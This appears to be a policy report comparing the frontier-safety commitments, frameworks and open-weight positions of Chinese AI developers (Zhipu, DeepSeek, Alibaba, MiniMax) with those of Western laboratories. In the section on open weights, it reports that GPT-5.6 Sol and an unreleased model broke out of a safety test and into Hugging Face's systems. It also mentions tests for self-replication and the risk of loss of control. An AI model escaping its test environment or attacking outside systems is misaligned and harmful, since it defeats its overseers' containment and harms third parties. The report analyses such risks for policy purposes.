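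CAICT followed up by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It planned to compile the best practices into a guide for the industry. It also encouraged companies to share their methods of evaluating risk, and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It did not tell companies to publish frameworks of their own.

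The alliance's commitments changed in July 2025 at a session of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, convened the session. Five companies that had not endorsed the original text signed the new version. The new version calls on companies to assess more thoroughly how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent such abuse in high-risk situations. Zhang and colleagues call this "a possible nod" to preventing catastrophic misuse.

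### How the two texts compare

| Subject | Seoul commitments (2024) | AIIA commitments (2024, with July 2025 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Before public release and throughout the model's life |
| Risks covered | Severe risks from frontier models | Safety and security in general; from 2025, also abuse in "frontier fields" |
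| Thresholds | Companies set them, explain them and monitor how close models come | From 2025, companies define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| Response to danger | Procedures fixed in advance for a model that reaches a threshold | A procedure for managing vulnerabilities and other risks, with timely repairs |
| Promise to stop | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds | None in the reported clauses |
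| Staff | Assigned roles, responsibilities and resources | Dedicated safety teams |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights, and defences against insiders | Protection of data and of AI hardware and software |
| Openness | A published framework, with further details for the home government | Greater transparency and outside oversight; CAICT asked for reports |

The two texts overlap most on testing and staff. The Chinese text is arguably firmer on testing because it commits companies to keep testing after release. It also mentions alignment checks, which suggests some concern with whether a model pursues the goals people intend. The Seoul text connects test results more closely to decisions.

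The 2025 clause on "realistic safety risk baselines", which the Future of Life Institute quotes, is the closest the Chinese commitments come to setting a threshold. A baseline could work as a threshold if a company had to act whenever a model failed to meet it, but the quoted clause includes no such requirement. In a comparison of company frameworks, the institute marks the Chinese commitments "Not Applicable" on turning risk tolerance into measurable limits. Concordia AI also found that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on defining critical thresholds than the original Chinese version did.

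The Chinese commitments also focus on a different kind of failure. One clause in the 2025 text commits companies to prioritize testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Testing whether a model gives wrong medical advice is useful to a hospital, but it would not show whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The clause on abuse in frontier fields could cover a test for that, but it doesn't specify which abilities companies should look for.

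DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu have endorsed only the Chinese text. Judging by its reported clauses, they have not promised to stop development at any point, so DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng can plan for models that develop their own successors, and Eddie Wu can make superintelligence Alibaba's goal.

### Whether they published frameworks

Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published the framework they promised at Seoul. They add that the problem extends beyond China, since eight of all 20 signatories had not published one. The failure rate was still higher among the Chinese companies, at three of three compared with five of the other 17. But three companies are too few to prove a national pattern, especially since one of them was no longer at the frontier.

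The Future of Life Institute confirmed, from evidence up to 3 June 2026, that Zhipu had no public framework. It found none at DeepSeek or Alibaba either, although neither had promised one under the Seoul commitments. Mistral had signed the commitments and also had no public framework. The latest finding on MiniMax and 01.AI comes from a June 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which counted frameworks published as of December 2025. Neither source would cover a framework that any of these companies issued in the summer or autumn of 2026.

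Developers have had a Chinese framework to copy since July 2025, so the lack of one does not explain the gap. That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as an example for developers. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work proceeds, and a model that crosses a red line may face limits on further development or release. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. For example, a model crosses a red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread.

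There are some signs that companies may still do this work without publishing a framework. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results. They also cite a Concordia AI survey in which three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. Unpublished tests may well lead a company to fix a dangerous model, but outsiders cannot confirm that it did.

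The companies' technical documents contain little more. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests for biological, chemical or cyber risk in material on the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it reviewed in 2026. Zhipu had released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its last round of safety evaluations, but gave no details of biological or chemical tests. By comparison, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test whether Claude Opus 4.7 could help with known weapons, and published their judgement of the model's strengths and weaknesses.

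Zhipu did publish GLM-5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic uses the same benchmark to assess how dangerous its models might be if attackers used them, but the institute notes that Zhipu's result was not part of a risk assessment. Zhipu could have used the result to help set a threshold, but it had no published rule for what score would require extra safeguards.

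Western companies have published more, but several have since weakened their promises. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause development if safety measures were inadequate. It argued that a company acting alone could not solve the problem. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided promises to pause, and that some companies now make their restraint depend on what competitors do. One of its reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

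This makes the Western record weaker evidence of restraint, but it also shows why publishing commitments is useful. Critics could identify Anthropic's retreat by comparing the new text with the old one. If Zhipu or MiniMax has quietly relaxed an internal limit, outsiders have no earlier text to compare it with.

### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on more than their frameworks. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Outside experts give each company a letter grade in each area, using fixed standards rather than ranking companies against each other. Each expert decides how much each indicator counts, and not every expert grades every area. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the six areas for an overall score. On its scale, 4.0 is an A, 2.0 is a C and anything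 below 0.7 is an F.

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
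| Zhipu | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three failing companies are xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (European), and the institute concludes that poor safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. That is fair for the lowest scorers, since xAI and Mistral both scored below Zhipu and Alibaba. But the difference between countries is large at the top of the table. No Chinese company reached half the score of Google DeepMind, the weakest of the three leaders.

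Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, DeepSeek's grade fell from a D to an F and Zhipu's from a D to a D-, while Alibaba's stayed at D-. The reviewers found Zhipu more open than the other Chinese companies and credited it for building some safety research into its products. They credited Alibaba for disclosing more about its models' tendency to misbehave. Neither Zhipu nor Alibaba has a safety framework, but both received a little credit in that area because they had signed commitments and had dedicated safety teams. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic".

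Zhipu and Alibaba did best on current harms, where both scored above Meta. This area includes safety benchmark results, privacy, military use and the handling of past incidents. They received failing grades in risk assessment and existential safety, which concern dangers that companies have to look for before anything goes wrong.

Some features of the index put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. One of the ten indicators on information sharing is whether a company reports under a scheme of the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. Another covers the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But two others, on whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the letter on superintelligence, helped Zhipu.

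More generally, the index relies mainly on public evidence, and the institute admits that it often cannot tell whether a company does little about safety or just discloses little. For example, reviewers criticised Alibaba for retaliating against a whistleblower but gave it a D- for governance, while Zhipu, with no such incident on record, received an F. The low grades are good evidence that the Chinese companies disclose little about safety, but weaker evidence of what happens inside them.

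MiniMax is the most important of the three companies that the index leaves out, because it signed the Seoul commitments and still releases large models.

### What Chinese law already requires

One possible reason Chinese companies make few voluntary safety commitments is that the state already regulates them. In its guidance to graders, the Future of Life Institute suggests that differences in regulation may be part of the explanation, and warns that American and Chinese companies are hard to compare fairly.

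Chinese companies do have legal obligations. Under 2023 rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, a company must register a public generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and pass a security assessment before releasing it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A technical standard of April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk and explains how to test for them. The standard is officially only a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge whether companies have obeyed the binding rules.

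A Chinese company that skips its assessment risks much more than the criticism a Seoul signatory would face for publishing no framework. Across the laws that apply to AI services, the institute lists fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service, loss of licences and, in some cases, prison.

But the mandatory assessments deal mostly with dangers other than frontier risks. The institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks or sets out how to assess them, and Zhang and colleagues also conclude that existing measures mainly concern content and security. National guidance on AI safety mentions loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

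A draft standard from Shanghai shows how regulators might close the gap. It lists several dangerous capabilities, including help with biological or chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. However, its section on what companies should evaluate covers only cyberattacks, with tests on malicious code, phishing emails and password cracking. Shenzhen's binding rule requires advance assessments of high-risk AI but does not specify which risks to assess. It also does not apply to Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are based elsewhere.

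Chinese law therefore does require an official check on the models these companies release. But that check does not replace a frontier safety framework, because a model can pass an assessment of its political content and still be able to help someone build a weapon.

The contrast between Chinese law and Western voluntary action has also become less accurate. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, and a similar New York law takes effect in 2027. These laws turn what began as a voluntary promise into a legal duty for the companies they cover. Zhang and colleagues want China, too, to require frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks and test for catastrophic risks. They argue that this would fit into the country's emergency-response system, which already treats prevention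 and early warning as separate stages.

### Outside tests of the models

Test results can be used to judge the models without relying on what their makers publish. In November 2025 CAICT reported on 15 code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could use a model to produce complete attack code. A frontier framework would need this kind of measurement to determine whether a model gives amateurs abilities that used to require an expert.

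Zhang and colleagues, who describe the test, do not identify the two models out of 15 that CAICT rated high risk or explain how it set the threshold. The result is therefore hard to compare with Western evaluations and does not show which of the three companies takes more care. But CAICT, which is affiliated with the Chinese government and independent of the companies, did find what it considers serious cyber risk in at least one of their models.

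The benchmarks in the AI Safety Index allow comparison across countries. Two are from Stanford University, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, which test resistance to harmful behaviour and compliance with government regulations and company policies. TrustLLM measures trustworthiness more broadly, and tests from the Center for AI Safety cover, for example, honesty under pressure and whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The reviewers thought Alibaba's results were "stronger than expected", while DeepSeek and Mistral performed much worse than the others.

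Good results on these benchmarks mainly show that a model behaves well with its safeguards in place. They are weaker evidence of what it could do for someone determined to misuse it, and the reviewers described passing as "basic functionality". The limitation is greater for DeepSeek's and Zhipu's open models, since anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Developers of open models would also need to test what those models can do with the refusals removed.

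## The case company heads make for open weights

Tang Jie and Liang Wenfeng both want companies to publish the weights of their strongest models, but for different reasons. Tang believes that openness makes AI safer. Liang argues that no company could keep the profits of AI to itself, and that giving up some of those profits makes DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI. He does not connect openness with safety. Together, the two men claim that openness makes AI safer, prevents monopoly, and speeds progress. These three claims need separate tests, because a fact that supports one can count against another.

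### Tang Jie's memo

Tang sent his memo, "The great wave has arrived" (巨浪已来), to Zhipu's staff on 11 July 2026. Most of it is about the company's ambitions. In the full Chinese text, printed in Wallstreetcn's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026), he defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, able to produce knowledge as original as the theory of relativity. He announces a two-year plan, Touch High (摸高), to pursue AGI instead of quick revenue. The plan covers long tasks, groups of autonomous agents and models that train themselves. Its fourth part, which Tang says he most wants to stress, is "extreme safety governance" (极致安全治理).

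In a separate passage, he argues that real *anquan* ("security" in Bloomberg's translation) comes from many people building, sharing and overseeing AI in the open, not from closed technology and barriers. His example is GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released under the MIT licence. He adds that frontier AI should not belong to a few people or be taken back at any moment by "a few rules".

Tang does not name these rules, but he probably had Washington in mind. GLM-5.2 came out just as the US government abruptly ordered a suspension of top American models overseas, according to Chang in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*. Business Standard reported that Anthropic briefly restricted some of its models after the government asked it to stop foreign nationals from using them. But Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models, and Popa (2026)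 pointed out in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* that Tang's own government might disagree with him.

Tang had defended openness before the events of the summer, though they may explain why he returned to the subject in July. On 8 January 2026, the day Zhipu's shares began trading, he wrote to staff that AGI puts people on an equal footing, is open and transparent, and should benefit everyone. Chen (陈归辞, 2026) published the letter in *智谱上市首日，唐杰发内部信*.

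According to Business Standard's summary of the July memo, Zhipu's founding principle is AI that serves national strategic purposes. In the Chinese text's passage on safety, Tang writes that AI must serve human wellbeing and national strategy, in that order. At present, openness may serve both. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* notes that open releases have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may win China some goodwill. But if the government decided that national strategy required keeping a model in China, Tang would have to choose between two of his principles, and he does not say which he would give up.

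The memo is also better evidence of Tang's views on advanced AI than the Future of Life Institute's paraphrase. He writes that work on superintelligence must go together with research on aligning it, or "superalignment". He argues that once a technology is powerful enough to change civilisation, society will permit it only if it is safe. He does not describe mass death or loss of control. Leading foreign developers, he notes, have held back their best models because of the risks, and he treats this as a reason for Zhipu to invest more in safety. He does not discuss whether Zhipu should hold back its own weights for the same reason.

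### Liang Wenfeng's reasons in 2024 and 2026

In July 2024 the journalist Lily Yu asked Liang how DeepSeek could protect its position if it gave its inventions away. She was thinking of a design DeepSeek had published that May, which cut part of a model's memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. Liang replied that when a technology is disruptive, a closed model gives only a temporary advantage, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which learned by doing the work.

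He said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, that its engineers were pleased to see others build on their work, and that publishing earned the company respect. He called open source more a cultural act than a commercial one. When Yu pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had started open and later closed, he promised that DeepSeek would not do the same, because building a strong technical ecosystem came first.

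Liang also said that Chinese companies had spent thirty years waiting for Western inventions and making money from applying them, and that it was time to contribute. He thought Nvidia led in chips because a whole Western technical community had worked together, and that Chinese AI needed a community of its own.

When Liang spoke to investors in May 2026, according to the leaked transcript, he still gave DeepSeek's vision as his first reason for openness, but this time he added a commercial argument. In Huxiu's text, he admits that openness and profit have usually conflicted, because a software company with a market of a few billion dollars a year might keep only a small fraction of it after opening its product. He says AI is different because it might eventually account for 10% of GDP. He argues that any company that tried to keep that much would meet too much resistance to succeed, while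 even a small share would make it rich.

The argument depends on DeepSeek's prices. Liang sets them so that a server earns back its purchase cost in ten months. If the server lasts five years, it brings in six times what it cost, which is probably the source of the sixfold profit he mentions. Over three years it would bring in 3.6 times its cost. Neither figure subtracts spending on electricity, staff or research.

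In National Business Daily's version, Liang explains that openness would hurt a company that wanted a hundredfold profit, because someone else could run its model and charge only twenty times the cost. An outside company that runs DeepSeek's models can't make a profit at DeepSeek's prices. Liang says DeepSeek runs them more efficiently than anyone else could, and he guesses that Alibaba's or Tencent's costs would be several times higher. If he is right, openness takes no revenue from DeepSeek as long as it keeps that lead.

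Published accounts differ on how firmly Liang Wenfeng committed to keeping DeepSeek's strongest models open. Phoenix Technology's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) quotes him as saying that the strongest models will also be open, because he sees no benefit in closing them. In that account, he was not afraid of competitors using the models and worried only that competitors would fail to get them running. Reuters, citing the state-owned outlet Yicai, wrote that DeepSeek was "likely" to keep its most advanced models open.

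*梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a third collection of remarks, by the outlet elsewhere, has a heading that calls openness the "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size. The outlet warns that its wording may differ slightly from the original. If Liang did put it that way, he was describing what suits DeepSeek now, and the company might decide otherwise if it grew much larger. That would be a weaker commitment than the flat promise he gave Yu in 2024.

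Liang told the investors that Zhipu's openness felt forced, while DeepSeek had always wanted to be open. Tang's letter of January 2026 only partly supports this. Tang admitted that short-term gains had sometimes distracted Zhipu and that DeepSeek's rise had woken it up, but the quality he admired in Liang was his devotion to AGI.

### MiniMax and 01.AI

Yan Junjie's MiniMax has published weights, while Kai-Fu Lee's 01.AI went from an open model to a closed one. These decisions do not show which of the three claims, if any, either man accepts. A founder may open one model to attract developers and close the next because customers have begun to pay.

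But 01.AI's history shows how openness helps a company that is behind. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, Meta's open model, and its architecture, and cites an article that called Lee's model a Llama lookalike. 01.AI later stopped training large models and built its business software on DeepSeek's models, so it gained from other developers' openness both before and after it stopped.

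### Progress and monopoly

The claim that openness speeds progress is well supported for companies that are catching up, as 01.AI's case suggests. It is less clear that openness advances the state of the art. Liang said in 2024 that any lead gained by keeping models closed is temporary, yet by his own estimate in 2026 China was still 12 to 18 months behind the United States, where the leading companies mostly keep their models closed. He blames a shortage of computing power and says that DeepSeek got this far with a twentieth of the American amount, according to HK01's summary of the meeting. If he is right, the American companies are ahead because of computing power rather than secrecy, and copying their published ideas is not enough to overtake them.

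Faster progress can also work against safety. Safety researchers outside the big companies can study an open model, but it also gives every developer a better starting point. Tang wants research on superalignment to keep pace with superintelligence, and openness helps with that only if it speeds up the research more than it speeds up the development of superintelligence.

If monopoly means control over who may use AI, the case for openness is strong. Once a hospital or government has downloaded a model, no company or foreign state can cut off its access. Tang wrote in his January letter that Malaysia has built a national AI platform on Zhipu's open models, which he presents as an advance for "sovereign AI". A country that relies on American models through an API can lose access to them, as the suspension in June showed. Openness protects access only to models already released, though, and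 Zhipu could keep its next one closed.

Liang's own account is less encouraging if monopoly means that a few companies make the models and collect most of the money. He expects the number of Chinese companies training large models to fall to three or four. He also tells investors that nobody else can profit from running DeepSeek's models at DeepSeek's prices, so most customers would have good reason to keep buying from DeepSeek. Openness still limits what DeepSeek can charge, because another company could run the same model for less if DeepSeek raised its prices far enough. A closed developer doesn't face that competition over its own model.

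### Does openness make AI safer?

Tang's safety claim holds only if outsiders examine a model and find its faults, someone corrects those faults, and defenders gain more from the model than attackers do.

Open weights make a model easier to examine. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can test it for as long as they like without asking Zhipu, including with its refusals removed. A company that sells access to a closed model can restrict such tests or block the tester's account.

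But outsiders who have the weights do not necessarily understand them, because nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code. Tang acknowledges this in his memo, where he calls AI systems black boxes. He plans to spend resources on the scale of ten billion (百亿级) on mechanistic interpretability, which is research into how a model's internal parts produce its decisions. Until that research succeeds, overseeing an open model mostly means testing how it behaves.

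Open models are much harder to correct. Suppose a tester finds that a model gives useful advice on making a dangerous virus. The developer of a closed model can correct the version on its servers for every user at once. Zhipu could publish a corrected GLM-5.2, but anyone who preferred the old version could keep it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, makes the same objection and adds that users can remove a released model's safeguards through further training. The oversight Tang describes can therefore reveal a danger that the developer cannot remove from copies people have already downloaded.

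The best evidence that open models help defenders comes from the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had broken out of a safety test and into the platform's systems. *智谱：开源即模型可以被自主部署* (IT Home [IT之家], 2026) reports Zhipu's account of what followed. Hugging Face's security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events, but commercial closed models refused to process logs that contained real attack code and passwords. The team instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the passwords inside the company and finished in hours work that might have taken days.

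Zhipu had an obvious interest in choosing this example, but it does show that a closed model's refusals can hinder the victim of an attack, and that a victim may need a model it can run privately. The attacking models were also closed, so keeping their weights secret had not prevented the harm. A closed developer could partly solve this problem by giving approved security teams a version with fewer refusals, though the teams would still have to send it their passwords.

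Attackers benefit from the same features. A model that will analyse malicious code for Hugging Face may also do so for a criminal. DeepSeek and Zhipu can look for suspicious requests from their API customers and close the accounts behind them, but they cannot monitor or cut off people who run the weights themselves.

GLM-5.3, which Zhipu announced in August 2026, shows how much a model can change after its release. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu attributed the improvements to post-training, in which developers refine a model's skills, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). The improvements included greater skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another well-equipped group could have tried to train the same skill into them. Few groups have Zhipu's data, staff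 and computers, but a test of GLM-5.2 at release would have underestimated what a capable developer could make of it two months later.

Supporters of open weights reply that criminals will get such models anyway, so honest people should have them for defence. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies have signed an open letter supporting this position, so Tang's conclusion has plenty of American support. The argument is convincing for a model no more capable than those already free to download. It does not justify the first release of a new and dangerous ability, because until then criminals have no model with that ability to download. Zhipu and DeepSeek compete to have the most capable open model, so they face decisions about such first releases more often than most companies.

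The effect of openness on safety also depends on the kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it, sometimes within hours. There is no comparably quick fix for a new disease, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update. Openness could also make loss of control worse, since nobody could switch off every copy of a model that had begun to act against people's wishes. Outside researchers might, however, have a better chance of noticing that tendency early. Tang's claim is therefore most plausible for cyber defence and independent testing, and he gives no reason to believe it for biological weapons or loss of control.

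Chinese officials have not fully accepted the claim either. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that a Chinese roadmap for AI standards reflects growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

### What a Chinese panel said in 2024

*Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) translates an exchange about openness and misuse between three prominent Chinese figures in Beijing in March 2024. Li Hang was head of research at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Zhang Hongjiang was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, often advises the government on technology. None of them headed one of the six companies, but all three had attended a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety that month.

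Li agreed with the computer scientist Harry Shum that a company's choice about openness depends on its business strategy and its position among competitors. He did not treat openness as a question of safety.

Zhang Hongjiang said that open and closed models both have safety problems, but that open ones are easier to verify and review, which is close to Tang's argument about oversight. Zhang also wanted every model to pass a safety certification before release, which Tang does not mention. He suggested that companies spend 10% or 15% of their research budgets on safety, because he thought AI might lead to human extinction.

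Xue wanted to encourage open source, especially in basic research, and let companies compete with closed products built on it. He accepted that extremists might misuse open models but thought that people who intend harm will always find a way, with open models or closed ones. He compared AI to biotechnology and said the important thing is to have a system to prevent and stop abuse.

Xue is right that closing a model does not stop every attacker, but a model can increase the number of attackers without changing anyone's intentions, by making an attack cheaper or bringing it within reach of people who lacked the skill. His comparison with biotechnology also supports some restrictions, since laboratories do not give dangerous pathogens to everyone who asks. Zhang Hongjiang's certification would deal with this problem better because it comes before release, when a company can still decide to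 withhold the weights.

### When to withhold weights

A certification needs a standard that a model can fail, and neither Tang nor Liang has offered one in the statements discussed here. Tang's memo sets no capability level at which Zhipu should withhold a model's weights. Liang told investors he saw no benefit in closing even the strongest models. Zhang Peng comes closest, because he signed the letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban would leave no superintelligent model whose weights could be published, but the letter doesn't cover the models that companies will build before then.

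According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu nevertheless said on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It planned to use that time to test and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also attributes the delay to the model's new cyber skills.

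The two-week delay was a departure from the idea that openness is always safer. Zhipu acted on the view that some abilities call for caution before publication, as it had promised in the Seoul commitments. However, it announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing, so it probably did not expect the results to prevent publication. Two weeks may be enough to improve a model's refusals, but users can remove those after downloading it. The delay would help more if Zhipu used it to give defenders early access, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had the model.

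A stated threshold would also have drawbacks, because tests for dangerous abilities are unreliable. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warns that an open model released under a badly set threshold spreads worldwide and gives criminals anywhere the chance to adapt it. Wrongly withholding a model does less harm, because the company can publish it later. This favours a cautious threshold, with a margin for abilities that others might add through further training.

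Other organisations have started to work on such limits. Concordia AI announced in August 2026 that several models had crossed a key threshold on its risk-monitoring platform. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the Chinese government may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理) of open models. If it does, officials could end up setting the limit that Tang and Liang have not specified.

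## What they say about working with Western laboratories

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Yan Junjie of MiniMax have both spoken at length about competition with the United States, Liang at his investor meeting in May 2026 and Yan in an interview that autumn. They talked mainly about chips, money and open models. In the published accounts, neither proposes joint safety work with an American laboratory. Such work has become harder to arrange since February 2026, when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and a third Chinese company, Moonshot, of copying abilities from its model Claude.

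### Three meanings of cooperation

Company heads use the word "cooperation" for at least three activities. Commercial access means cross-border trade, such as buying American chips, renting cloud computing or selling Chinese models to foreign customers. Scientific exchange means researchers reading each other's papers, building on each other's open models and changing employers. Safety coordination means competing laboratories sharing tests for dangerous abilities, telling each other about incidents or agreeing on limits to what they will build.

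Buying chips, building on published models and coordinating on safety require very different amounts of trust. A company needs a willing seller and an export licence to buy chips, and it needs nobody's consent to build on a published model. To coordinate on safety, it has to show a competitor its weaknesses, or hold back trusting that the competitor is doing the same. A company head who praises cooperation may therefore want chips and customers but have no interest in shared safety tests.

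Official statements about cooperation are often vague. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry said China and the United States were major AI powers and should strengthen cooperation, and called for AI development that is "open, inclusive, universally beneficial". All three activities would fit that description, but the statement doesn't commit China to any of them.

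### Liang Wenfeng on computing power

Liang told investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources", according to meeting minutes described in Zhang Yushuo's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He attributed every visible difference in talent, models and applications to computing power. The minutes, like the longer transcript, are unconfirmed.

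Liang said the largest models have about 800 billion active parameters, the ones used to process any one piece of text, while China's most advanced have tens of billions. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of the larger size even if it spent all its new funding on computing. Its machines, most of which had arrived in the previous two months, were equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. He estimated that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, but still hoped to cut the gap to between three and six months.

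The minutes attribute the shortage to American export controls, which keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, and to China's lower investment in AI. Only the controls are a matter of international cooperation, and DeepSeek would still have to pay for the chips if the United States lifted the controls.

Liang therefore wants commercial access from abroad, and he doesn't insist that it be American. Reuters quotes him as hoping to buy chips "at a reasonable price" so that DeepSeek doesn't have to make its own. DeepSeek already works closely with Huawei. According to the minutes, Huawei's 950 SuperPod, a large cluster of AI chips, is comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. The main obstacle is how many Huawei can produce. DeepSeek has also developed its own programming language to depend less on Nvidia's software, which reportedly reduces performance by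 1% to 2%. If these claims are right, an American offer to sell chips in return for safety promises would lose value as Huawei's output grows.

In 2024 Liang had explained the difference between the two countries in another way. Asked why DeepSeek's V2 model had surprised Silicon Valley, he said that innovations appear in the United States every day, but Americans were surprised to see a Chinese company join them as an innovator instead of a follower. Xinmin Weekly (2025) printed the answer under a heading that described the real gap as one of originality, not just time. Two years after giving that answer, he no longer treated originality as the main problem. DeepSeek's own success may have persuaded him that Chinese researchers could innovate. But he was also speaking to people whose money would pay for computing power, and blaming a shortage of computing power was the explanation most likely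 to help him raise that money.

At the start of the meeting, Liang says DeepSeek's founding team acted out of great goodwill (善意) towards the world and believed their work would be useful to humanity, according to a copy of the transcript hosted by Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site. This ambition is wider than beating the United States, but it includes no plan for working with anyone there.

### Yan Junjie on two ecosystems

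Yan's interview appeared on *Invest in Progress*, a podcast from the British investment trust Scottish Mortgage. The interviewer, Lawrence Burns, is an investment manager at the trust, which bought shares in MiniMax's stock-market listing, so he had a stake in the company. Two Chinese articles, Zimubang's (字母榜) *闫俊杰最新访谈* and Tang Puji's (汤普济, 2026) *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈*, written for the news site Guancha, reported the interview on 8 November 2026.

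Like Liang, Yan called computing power a constant constraint, but he thought scarcity had also made his staff better engineers and researchers. MiniMax designs its models to run well on any chip. According to Zimubang, Yan had told Burns in December 2025 that the best Chinese models reached about 95% of the performance of the leading American ones at a tenth of the cost. When Burns now asked what had changed, Yan gave no new percentage and said that the last 5% might be much harder than the first 95%. He thought the two countries' models had improved at about the same speed for three years, which would mean that the Chinese models were not catching up.

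Neither the 95% nor Liang's 12 to 18 months comes with a method of measurement. Tang Puji cites a measured gap from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. In March 2026 the leading American model had a rating of 1,503 on Arena, where people compare answers from competing models, and the leading Chinese model had 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings, users would be expected to prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400))). That is a small gap, but Arena measures which answers people like. A model could do well there and still be a year behind on the hardest research or programming tasks, which matter more to Liang's plan for AI that builds its own successors.

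Yan described the American AI ecosystem as closed and backed by enormous capital, and the Chinese one as collaborative and driven by efficiency. He did not expect the two to follow the same path. By collaboration he meant scientific exchange through open weights, and Americans already take part in it. For example, the American company fal.ai further trained MiniMax's video model H3 and produced a version that Yan said generates five seconds of video in three seconds. He counted about 300 open models built on H3 in the two weeks after its release, and said MiniMax intended to keep publishing weights until AGI arrives.

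This exchange is useful to both companies, because fal.ai gets a model and MiniMax learns what others can do with it. Neither company learns much from it about the other's safety practices. It also does little to connect MiniMax with OpenAI or Anthropic, whose leading models are closed.

At the end of the interview, Yan said that AGI is too important to belong to any one company, country or organisation, and that the users, developers and researchers who help it grow should share in its abilities. In the two Chinese accounts, he discusses who should own and benefit from AI but does not call for safety limits agreed between countries, although someone with his view could easily support them.

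### One interview, two audiences

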